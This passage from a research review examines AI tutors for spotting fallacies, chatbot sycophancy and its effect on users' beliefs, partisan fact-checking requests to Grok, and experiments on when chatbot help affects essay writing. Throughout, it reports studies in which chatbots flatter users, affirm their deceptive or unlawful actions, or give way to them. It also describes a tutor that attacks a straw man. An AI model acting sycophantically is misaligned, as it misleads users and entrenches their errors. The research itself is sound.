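| Gives a complete argument with a clear flaw | Refutes it | Says that blaming coverage alone ignores how well people manage the system |

If more than one response would fit, LFTutor uses the one nearest the top of the table. In the last step, it writes a reply of up to 60 words, and a language model separately checks whether the reply follows the chosen approach and stays on the subject. If the reply fails this check, LFTutor rewrites it.

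Two of LFTutor's instructions could affect what a learner takes away. The first, which fits Downes's advice, is not to name fallacies, because plain chatbots tended to use terms such as "ad hominem" without explaining them. The second is to maintain its position and try not to be convinced. Shi and colleagues had found in a pilot study that GPT-4o, playing a teacher without this instruction, gave up its view in 85 of 100 conversations.

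### A conversation about war and safety

One participant discussed a statement from a US presidential debate. The speaker said that the president had rushed the country into a war and pushed allies away, and that this had left America less safe than it ought to be.

LFTutor first split the statement into its parts. It then objected that the speaker gave no evidence for the warrant, which was that the president's actions had made America less safe. The participant answered that the president had caused the war with Russia by trying to bring Ukraine into NATO, and that the war had cost Americans a lot of money and raised the risk of nuclear war.

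LFTutor replied that this did not prove a direct link. When the participant insisted that it did, LFTutor asked why they assumed so without considering other causes. The participant pointed to Russia's repeated warnings that it would go to war over the issue. LFTutor asked for examples connecting those warnings to America's safety. The participant said that relations with Russia had been good until NATO tried to expand, and that Russia's ceasefire terms included a promise that Ukraine would never join.

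The questions had drawn out checkable reasons, but LFTutor missed a much simpler problem. The debates in the collection took place between 1960 and 2020, so the speaker could not have been talking about the full-scale war that began in 2022.

LFTutor next objected that the participant had not shown the president's actions to be the "sole cause" of the danger. The participant replied that they were only claiming the actions were one of the main causes, and that nobody could analyse every factor in international politics. LFTutor answered that the original statement needed proof that "these actions alone" had made the country significantly less safe.

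LFTutor was attacking a straw man, a stronger claim than either the speaker or the participant had made. The participant objected, but LFTutor held its position, as its instructions required.

### What the scores measure

Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with two simpler tutors. One was a plain model told to convince the student that the statement was invalid. The other had the same instructions plus a list of common tutoring faults to avoid. GPT-4o powered all three tutors and played the student in 1,000 conversations with each. Another model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each conversation avoided eight faults. The table gives the percentage that did.

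| What the tutor had to do | Plain model | Warned model | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the subject | 69.3 | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| Keep its view of the statement ("Stance Change") | 8.7 | 48.1 | 87.9 |
| Do more than repeat the student's words | 13.0 | 42.5 | 78.3 |
| Challenge the student's argument | 54.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Ask for evidence | 11.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Avoid vague advice, such as to consider the broader context | 43.4 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
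| Avoid unexplained names of fallacies | 49.2 | 27.6 | 95.0 |
| Lead the discussion | 4.4 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| Average | 31.2 | 61.5 | 84.5 |

Two of the plain model's overall scores are doubtful because they don't match Shi and colleagues' breakdown by type of fallacy. The plain model's overall score for avoiding repetition is 13% of conversations, but the range in the breakdown is 39–59%. Its overall score for challenging the student is 55%, but the range in the breakdown is 11–25%. Its average is about the same either way.

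The warned model did far better than the plain one, but in long conversations it tended to let the student take over. LFTutor gets new instructions for every reply, which seems to prevent this. In a smaller test with 100 statements, letting LFTutor use several approaches in one reply cut its "Stance Change" score from 88% to 61%. Removing the final check cut its score for requesting evidence from 96% to 55%.

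These scores mainly show that LFTutor does what its designers wanted. Shi and colleagues drew up a list of faults, built a system to avoid them and then scored it on the same list. For instance, LFTutor rarely uses a fallacy's name without explaining it, because it isn't allowed to use the names.

The models are also old, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Shi and colleagues tested Llama and Gemini with 200 statements each. LFTutor raised the average score from 60.6% to 77.9% with Llama and from 79.5% to 87.9% with Gemini. But it made some things worse with Gemini, including the share of conversations without mere repetition, which fell from 98% to 62%. A better model probably needs less of the kind of help LFTutor provides.

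### Twenty people debate the tutors

Shi and colleagues also tested LFTutor on people. They chose five debate excerpts with hard-to-spot fallacies and asked 59 people whether each contained one. They kept the two most often judged free of fallacies, then recruited 20 participants who thought both were valid. Eighteen of the 20 had at least a master's degree, many in technical subjects, so they were not typical laypeople.

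Each participant debated the plain model and LFTutor for five to ten rounds each, and rated both from 1 to 5. On the eight faults, 1 meant the fault appeared in every reply and 5 meant it never did. LFTutor scored significantly better on everything except repetition (*p* = 0.08). It averaged 3.10 for keeping its view, compared with 1.75 for the plain model. But 3.10 is only near the middle of the scale, so LFTutor may have seemed less firm to people than to the automatic judge.

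Participants also rated how helpful the conversations were, and LFTutor averaged 4.15 compared with 3.35 for the plain model. This rating is the closest the study comes to measuring learning, but it comes from a single question about whether participants had learned anything about proving the logical validity of the statement. People often misjudge how much they have learned, and participants may have rated LFTutor higher because it was a livelier opponent.

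The participants did not judge any new arguments after the conversations, either that day or later, so we don't know whether they became better at spotting fallacies or whether they would look for them equally hard in arguments for and against their own side. Shi and colleagues did not record the participants' politics. One excerpt accused a candidate of being a "cheerleader for Communist China" and the other criticised a president for rushing into war, so participants could have felt quite differently about the two excerpts. But twenty people would have been too few to show how much those feelings mattered.

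### What a learner might take away

LFTutor might reduce one-sided reasoning because it criticises an argument that the learner is defending. The learner therefore can't assume, as the negotiators did, that the lesson is about other people. Nine of the 20 participants praised its guidance, including the way it prompted them to think more deeply. Learners who have had to supply evidence for a favourite claim, and found less than they expected, might check the next such claim without help.

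However, the negotiators who benefited had found the weaknesses in their own case themselves. LFTutor looks for the weaknesses while the learner defends the statement. In the trial, participants were told to play an opponent who saw no fallacy and to defend that position. The experiments by Little and Nunnari and by Spamann suggest this could backfire, because their participants came to favour whichever side they had to argue for. A learner who spends 25 minutes inventing defences for a statement might get better at defending it.

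Learners might also use the chatbot's technique on their opponents. LFTutor most often objects that the speaker has not ruled out other causes. People could raise this objection to nearly every causal claim in politics, including true ones. A supporter of rent control who reads that it reduced building in one city can reply that interest rates and planning rules matter too, and ask for proof that rent control alone was responsible. If she doesn't ask the same of a report that rent control kept families in their homes, she has learned what Yudkowsky calls a fully general counterargument and uses it only against her opponents.

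Both outcomes are plausible, and a learner could show some of each. The trial can't tell us which is more common.

### A tutor that does not give way

Holding a position is good only when the position is right, and the study did not test whether LFTutor could recognise a sound argument. Annotators had already labelled every statement in the study as fallacious, so a chatbot that rejected every argument would have done very well on "Stance Change".

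This measure can reward a tutor for rejecting a reasonable point, as two conversations about the Cold War show. The speaker had said that America won because it invested in its military, and also because it had the political will and made the right decisions. With the warned model, the simulated student eventually suggested that the speaker had meant investment was one important cause among several. The model reasonably accepted this, but then agreed with whatever the student said for the rest of the conversation. The student made much the same suggestion to LFTutor, which kept asking for proof that investment alone had been decisive. The warned model loses a mark for accepting the suggestion, while LFTutor keeps one for refusing it.

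Shi and colleagues recognise part of the problem and advise people to use LFTutor only with established examples of fallacies, which they say leave no room for other interpretations. But they chose the two excerpts for their human trial because many readers saw nothing wrong with them. More than half the statements in their collection are appeals to emotion, and people can reasonably disagree about when such an appeal is a fallacy. Boudry raises this difficulty about teaching fallacies from real examples.

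The tutor can also misidentify the fallacy, as the plain GPT-4o tutor did in 12% of conversations in the pilot study. Shi and colleagues did not consider this common enough to count as a problem, so it is not among the eight measures. But such errors matter more in a tutor instructed not to change its position.

### Asking instead of telling

LFTutor mixes questions with explanations and rebuttals, so its results can't show which of them helps people most. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared questions with explanations. Its 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. (The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants.) Some participants had no help, some saw an AI's explanation of its verdict, and some saw the relevant information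 phrased as a question.

In an example from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, the statement was that violent video games cause aggression, and the evidence was that one player had stabbed another after losing a game. The AI asked whether one player's aggression means that anyone who plays a violent game will be aggressive. The question draws attention to the weak step but leaves the reader to decide whether it fails.

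People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help. According to the MIT Media Lab, they were also more eager to check other sources. This fits what Lord and colleagues found about considering the opposite.

Danry and colleagues report an advantage for flawed statements. A pointed question suggests that something is wrong, so it could also make people doubt sound statements. The experiment measured how well people did with the AI's help, not how well they would do later without it. The AI was always right, so participants never faced a misleading question. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends the technique but warns that attempts to stop people relying too much on AI can backfire.

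### How often models choose the right fallacy

AI models make mistakes when identifying fallacies. *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models from 2024 could find the 14 fallacies in three documents and label each one from a list of 25. GPT-4o labelled one correctly and o1 labelled three. Single words seemed to trigger some of o1's false alarms. It reported scapegoating where a writer used the word "blame", and personal attacks where a writer used an insult such as "charlatan".

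The researchers also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed fallacies and wrong labels. The models scored 0.05 and 0.08, while three trained annotators scored between 0.59 and 0.73. The annotators had an advantage because the answers they later agreed on were counted as correct. Both models are about two years old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) reports more recent results, though still with models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers used three collections of fallacies. The first consists of short examples from educational websites, in 13 categories. Six models given only the category names were right 56–63% of the time. The best result was 74.2%, from OpenAI's o4-mini, after the researchers added similar examples with explanations and a list of patterns typical of each fallacy.

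These figures look much better than the CAMPFIRE scores, but the task was easier. Every example contained a fallacy, so the models only had to identify which one. They did not have to search a whole document for it, and they could not mistake a sound argument for a fallacy.

The second collection comes from US presidential debates and is an earlier version of the one LFTutor uses. Given only the names of the fallacies, o4-mini was right 67.3% of the time. But 62.5% of the test examples were in one category, emotional language, so a program that always gave that answer would have done nearly as well. When the researchers showed o4-mini the most similar example of each fallacy, it was right 81.7% of the time.

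Only the third collection, which consists of Reddit comments, includes some with no fallacy. On that collection, o4-mini was right 82.8% of the time when given just the names. This is encouraging, but Nahar's more recent models, including GPT-5.2, were worse at separating sound comments from fallacious ones than people who saw no label. Performance seems to depend heavily on the material, and a tutor that works with whatever its users bring will have to handle many kinds.

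Some of the models' wrong answers are defensible. In one example, a doctor justifies a treatment by saying that the department has used it for years and is happy with the results. The collection lists this as an appeal to irrelevant authority, while o4-mini labeled it an appeal to popularity. When Papadopulos and colleagues prompted o4-mini for five guesses, its first guess matched the listed answer 66.7% of the time, and one of the five matched 88.5% of the time. Human annotators also disagree. Those who worked on CAMPFIRE often chose different labels for the same passage when working alone, even though they had detailed tests for each fallacy.

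A tutor's mistakes and debatable labels give learners grounds to dispute its verdicts, and they may do so only when a verdict is unwelcome. Suppose the café owner asks a tutor to check all twenty arguments about closing the high street. On each side, it correctly rejects four of the five flawed arguments and wrongly rejects one of the five sound ones. That leaves five arguments on each side, so her odds stay even. She then disputes all five rejections on her own side and none on the other.

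If the tutor always gives way, she gets all five of her arguments back. She then has ten arguments against five, and her odds are 2^5 to 1, or 32 to 1 (about 97%). If the tutor never gives way, she stays at even odds, although it has thrown out a sound argument on each side. This is the best case for a tutor that never gives way. If the tutor gives way only when she is right, she gets back one sound argument and ends at 2 to 1. To return to even odds, she would also have to dispute the tutor's mistake on the other side.

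## Chatbots that agree with the user, and users who choose what gets checked

A tutor that gives way to every complaint is an extreme case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or support what they already think. LFTutor's designers told it to hold its position to prevent this. But even an impartial tutor can leave people with a one-sided picture if they decide what it checks.

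Suppose the café owner gives all twenty arguments to a sycophantic tutor and mentions which answer she hopes for. It reports four of the five flaws on the opposing side but only one of the five on hers, so she accepts nine arguments against six and ends at 8 to 1. Now suppose an impartial tutor finds four-fifths of the flaws in anything she submits. She submits only the ten opposing arguments and checks the ten on her own side herself, finding one flaw. She again accepts nine against six and ends at 8 to 1. Better training of the tutor could solve the first problem but not the second, because the impartial tutor's answers were already fair.

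### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied the first problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Wason's players mostly tested numbers that fitted their guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12 and learn that it was allowed. But the real rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Since 8-10-12 fits both rules, testing it could not show the player that the guess was wrong.

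In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw three numbers, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the later examples depended on which chatbot they had.

| Chatbot | How it chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
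|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess (8-10-12 for "goes up by two") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess (2-8-14 for "goes up by two") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Default | No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants given random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. But 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, so the two groups' ratings may come from somewhat different kinds of people.

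The disconfirming chatbot helped less than the random one, perhaps because its examples could suggest another rule that was too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps". Discovery did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots (*p* = 0.143).

A fifth chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to finding the rule.

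### Why an ideal reasoner is misled too

Players of this game have little reason to prefer one rule to another, so motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation. Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples would mislead even someone who updates her beliefs perfectly, if she assumes they are a fair sample.

To see why, suppose closing a high street to traffic raises shops' takings in 80% of towns. A hundred people know only that the figure is either 80% or 20%, and think the two equally likely, so fifty guess 80% and fifty guess 20%. Each asks a chatbot what happened in one town that tried it.

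A fair chatbot picks a town at random, so 80 people hear that takings rose and 20 hear that they fell. A rise is four times as likely if closures usually help as if they don't, so people who hear of a rise become 80% confident that closures usually help, and the others drop to 20%. The average confidence is 68%, so the group has moved towards the truth.

A sycophantic chatbot picks a town as if the user's guess were correct. Of the fifty who guessed that closures usually help, forty hear of a rise and ten of a fall. For the other fifty, the numbers are reversed. Half the group is now 80% confident that closures usually help and half is 20% confident, so the average is still 50%.

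This holds whenever people guess in proportion to their beliefs. If *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what people knew at first and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example, then the average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) across the group equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀). Taken together, the examples match what the group expected to see, so the group learns nothing from them.

Individuals do become more certain, though. If the chatbot describes ten towns to someone who guessed that closures usually help, she will typically hear of eight rises and two falls. Her odds in favor of that guess go from even to 4,096 to 1 (4^6). Someone who guessed the opposite becomes just as certain of that. Both weigh the examples correctly, but they wrongly assume that the chatbot chose the towns without regard to what they had said. If they knew how it chose, they would stay at even odds.

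United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model with a similar result. A chatbot validates a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot validates that too. Even an ideal reasoner can end up very confident in a false belief.

### A sycophantic chatbot that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found much more encouraging results. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty. The set included how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions without help and others after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three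 minutes.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was agreeable and flattering in all thirty tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 models besides the original two, and every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations.

Even so, the chats moved people away from their first leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A chat with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, setting a price for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of widening (*p* = 0.054). The overall reduction fell to 0.13 when the analysis used people's certainty instead of their choice in the three yes-or-no decisions.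 Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

In some chats, the chatbot also had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer narrowed the gap, which was about the same as with no chat (*p* = 0.34). So sycophancy does seem to push people apart, but something else in the ordinary chatbot outweighed it.

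Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Suppose someone knows four of the five good reasons for her view and one of the five against it. If each reason for her view doubles the odds that it is right and each reason against halves them, her three extra reasons put the odds at 8 to 1. A mildly sycophantic chatbot mentions three reasons for her view, all of which she knew, and two against it, both new to her. She now has four reasons for and three against, so her odds fall to 2 to 1. A more sycophantic chatbot mentions all five reasons for her view and one new one against it. She then has five reasons for and two against, so her odds stay at 8 to 1.

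This may explain much of the difference from the guessing game. A confirming example such as 8-10-12 gives no hint of what the player has missed, whereas more than a third of the considerations in the ordinary chats went against the participant's leaning. The comparisons also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots with one another. An ordinary chatbot could be better than none and still much worse than an unbiased source.

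The findings on confidence agree more closely. After an ordinary chat, people made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were more certain of their decisions. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less and increased certainty more, although the difference in errors was not always significant. A student who feels more certain after a tutoring session may therefore have learned something, or may only have heard her own view repeated.

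### Political attitudes and personal quarrels

Dividing $3 with a stranger is a low-stakes decision. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or self-image, and two other groups have tested sycophancy on such topics.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also came away thinking themselves more intelligent and more empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Attitudes changed only with models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the reverse, and only some of the time.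 Ordinary chatbots may therefore be fairly harmless on political topics too, though they didn't bring people closer together on them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in personal conflicts. In one of these experiments, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one.

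A quarrel is a good test of motivated reasoning because most people want to have been in the right. Having to list the weaknesses in their own case helped Babcock's negotiators, and the sycophantic chatbot did roughly the opposite. However, the experiment compared two kinds of chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been more willing to make up if they hadn't talked to a chatbot.

The experiments had mixed results on whether people like sycophantic chatbots. Rathje's participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and thought it less biased. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may value agreement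 more when discussing their politics or marriage with a chatbot than when using it to estimate a tax bill. If so, a tutor that criticises political arguments fairly could lose users to one that doesn't.

### Tutors with a political identity

A tutor might also become one-sided because of the character it plays. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models personas, such as a political identity, and tested them on two tasks from research on people: telling true headlines from false ones and interpreting numerical evidence, including gun-control data like Kahan's.

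Models with personas were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without personas. Political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the answer fit their assigned politics. For example, a 90% increase would take a model from 40% correct when the answer conflicted with its assigned politics to 76% correct when it fit. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly didn't work, much as the reminder to be neutral failed with Spamann's law students.

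The bias seems to depend on the persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on models without personas, and the models did not behave as people would be expected to. They showed no sign of reasoning like partisans by default, though they could still be biased in ways that people aren't.

Developers might want a tutor to adapt to its user's identity, because people may take criticism better from someone on their own side. A conservative student, for example, could have a tutor that talks like a fellow conservative. Dash's results suggest that such a tutor might also misjudge evidence in the same direction as its student, and that telling it to be fair would not reliably prevent this.

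These results don't show that a tutor must know nothing about its user. Dash and colleagues gave the model a persona rather than information about a user's identity. Diana and colleagues use learners' values to predict which arguments those learners will judge too leniently, which doesn't require a persona. A developer could have one model judge the argument without any information about the user, and have another use that information only to choose exercises and wording.

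### Checking the other side's posts

The second problem arises when the system is fair but people choose what it checks. The clearest evidence that they choose along party lines comes from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading. X shows a note if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Allen, Martel and Rand studied Community Notes in 2022, when it was called Birdwatch. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports their finding that contributors were more likely to judge posts negatively when they came from political opponents. Contributors were also more likely to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

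Most of the criticism was nevertheless sound. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. This standard is lenient because the other fact-checkers may have disagreed. Still, like the shop manager, contributors seem to have found real errors while being selective about what they checked. Martel suggests that partisanship is a good incentive to check facts.

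One party's posts may attract more criticism because they contain more errors. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, examined 98,685 posts for which users had requested notes, and found that posts from Republicans were more likely to receive a note than posts from Democrats. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* reports a similar imbalance. One of the researchers, Mohsen Mosleh, argues that bias among fact-checkers can't explain it. His argument has some force because X displays only notes that people with differing views find helpful. Allen's study concerns a different kind of bias, in how the same contributors treat the two sides.

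### Who asks Grok about whom

People on X can also ask Grok to check a post by tagging it in a reply, and the chatbot answers publicly. No one else has to agree that the post deserves a check. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests sent to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. If people mainly wanted to catch out their opponents, each group would ask mostly about the other's posts. At first sight, then, selective scrutiny fits the Democrats' behavior but not the Republicans'.

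Part of the explanation may be what people see. Suppose a Republican sees 900 posts from her own side and 100 from the other, and asks about nine of the first and four of the second. Most of her requests concern her own side, but she is four times as likely to question a post from the other side (4% compared with 1%). To measure selective scrutiny, a researcher would need to know which posts each person saw but did not ask about. The quality of the posts also matters, because both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

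Someone who asks a chatbot about a post from her own side may hope to hear that it is true, rather than doubt it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 messages to Grok by purpose. About 18% asked it to verify something, while 12.5% were part of a debate, in which people challenged a view or looked for supporting arguments. Debate made up a larger share of messages from repeat users than from one-time users (18.6% against 10.3%), and verification a smaller share. People who find Grok useful in arguments may be more likely to come back, but most people in the sample used it only once.

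Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected more than 180,000 conversations and found that people often call on Grok to settle political disputes. One exchange shows how a series of questions can be selective. A user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. Grok answered that they were usually mild, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and added that some studies suggested thimerosal might be more toxic in combination with methylmercury. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and then whether the CDC was a reliable source. The user questioned the source of the reassuring claim but not the studies behind the alarming one. Each question was reasonable, and Grok could have answered all of them impartially without correcting this imbalance.

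People also choose their own questions when they use a search engine. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about a debated topic with either a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users reported an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58, and the two groups did not differ in critical reasoning. The experiment involved only about 200 people, but it gives no sign that chatbots make self-directed research worse.

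There is little evidence on selective requests. Apparently, no experiment has given people equally good arguments on both sides, offered them an impartial chatbot and counted which arguments they submitted. The records from X are a poor substitute, because people there ask in public, often with an audience in mind, and some tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used a language model to classify 47,899 requests to Grok, and it judged 24% of them to be rhetorical or to contain no question.

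### Accepting an unwelcome verdict

Selective checking would do less harm if it sometimes found that the other side was right. Among the questioned posts that Grok rated true or false in Wack and Warren's sample, it rated 51% as true, so someone who submits only her opponents' posts may often be told that the posts are true. Community Notes can't have this effect because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading, even though contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the same sample.

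People seem to change their minds in response to AI verdicts, at least in experiments. When Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by chatbots, the participants' beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checkers. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. People who ask Grok to check facts are also more often Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats.

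Other studies differ on who responds to AI fact-checking. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers were generally better than human ones at reducing belief in false news, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment with fictional posts and is more hopeful about conservatives.

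A chatbot that people don't associate with either political party might be able to correct them with less risk of backfiring than a human critic. In his newsletter, J.M. Berger summarises research by Reinero, Harris and colleagues, who found that fact-checks helped slightly overall. But a check was 52% more likely to backfire, leaving people more convinced of a false claim, if it came from someone they saw as a political opponent. The results for Grok suggest that a chatbot can lose its advantage once people associate it with a party.

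In these experiments, the researchers chose what people saw. People who ask for a check themselves might be more open to the answer because they want to know what's true, or less open because they want support for what they already believe. Neither Wack and Warren nor Bobek and colleagues could observe whether the people who asked Grok believed its answers.

A user who dislikes a verdict can also ask another chatbot. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 53% of the posts that both had checked, and in 14% of cases one called the post true and the other false. Suppose each of two chatbots has an even chance of supporting the café owner on a disputed point, regardless of what the other says. If she asks only one, she gets the answer she wants half the time. If she asks the second whenever the first doesn't support her, she gets it three-quarters of the time, even though neither chatbot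 favours her.

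## AI help and critical-thinking training in writing and decision tasks

Some people ask a chatbot for a summary before reading anything, while others write a full draft and then ask what they have missed. Three experiments published in 2026 tested AI help with writing or decisions, and one also tested training in reasoning. The topics were a made-up pollution dispute, university merchandise and house prices, so probably few participants cared which answer was right.

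### A chatbot early, late or never

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 Americans to play members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered $19 million if the city dropped its lawsuits and any future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept, using seven documents that included a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

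Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They were randomly split into four equal groups, which could use a chatbot only in the first third of that time, only in the final third, throughout, or not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had all seven documents.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument on a prepared list, each reference to a document and each judgement of how trustworthy a source was. It lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised as many documents as they could from memory.

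The myside score is the absolute difference between the number of valid arguments for the deal and the number against it. An essay with five valid arguments on one side and one on the other scores 4, regardless of which side has more.

| Time | Chatbot access | Essay score | Documents recalled | Valid arguments | Myside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Early | 3.80 | 1.96 | 3.72 | 3.13 |
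| 10 minutes | Throughout | 3.49 | 1.85 | 3.26 | 2.63 |
| 10 minutes | Late | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.58 | 2.03 |
| 10 minutes | None | 2.75 | 2.11 | 3.03 | 2.49 |
| 30 minutes | Early | 4.51 | 2.23 | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| 30 minutes | Throughout | 4.71 | 2.03 | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| 30 minutes | Late | 5.77 | 2.56 | 5.25 | 3.42 |
| 30 minutes | None | 5.76 | 2.99 | 5.12 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late, many of whom hardly used it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, though none of the differences between essay scores was individually significant. There is strong evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available (*p* < 0.001). The extra 20 minutes raised scores by three or four points for people who started without the chatbot, but by only about one point for those who started with it.

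People who started with the chatbot seem to have read less. Given 30 minutes, those with constant access looked at an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those with no chatbot, and they remembered significantly less afterwards. The chatbot showed them an average of 6.73 valid arguments, almost twice as many as it showed late users, but they put fewer arguments in their essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so asking people how well they had reasoned would not have revealed these differences.

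### Where the balance came from

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got chatbot access late had a significantly lower myside score than those with no chatbot (3.42 against 4.41), although both groups wrote about the same number of arguments. Constant access also lowered the score significantly, but those essays contained fewer arguments, which left less room for a high score.

Counting the arguments on the side with fewer of them separates balance from length. If an essay has *n* arguments and a myside score of *d*, that side has (*n* − *d*)/2 arguments. In the 30-minute groups, the average is about 0.9 with late access, 0.5 with constant access and 0.4 with early access or none. In the 10-minute groups, it is about 0.3 regardless of access. So only people with late access and 30 minutes included much more of the other side, and they still averaged less than one argument for it.

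The calculation also casts doubt on Zhi and colleagues' suggestion that long independent work can entrench one-sided reasoning. They base this on the myside score of people without a chatbot, which rose from 2.49 with 10 minutes to 4.41 with 30. But people given 30 minutes also wrote more. The difference between the two sides was 82% of their arguments with 10 minutes and 86% with 30, so people were nearly as one-sided when they had less time.

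Zhi and colleagues compared each late user's essay just before chatbot access began with the final version. Of the 48 late users with 30 minutes, 15 made their essays more balanced after access began. Eight of them had argued only against the deal and then added about two arguments for it, which the chatbot had also mentioned. One had decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the writer added that accepting would bring immediate financial relief.

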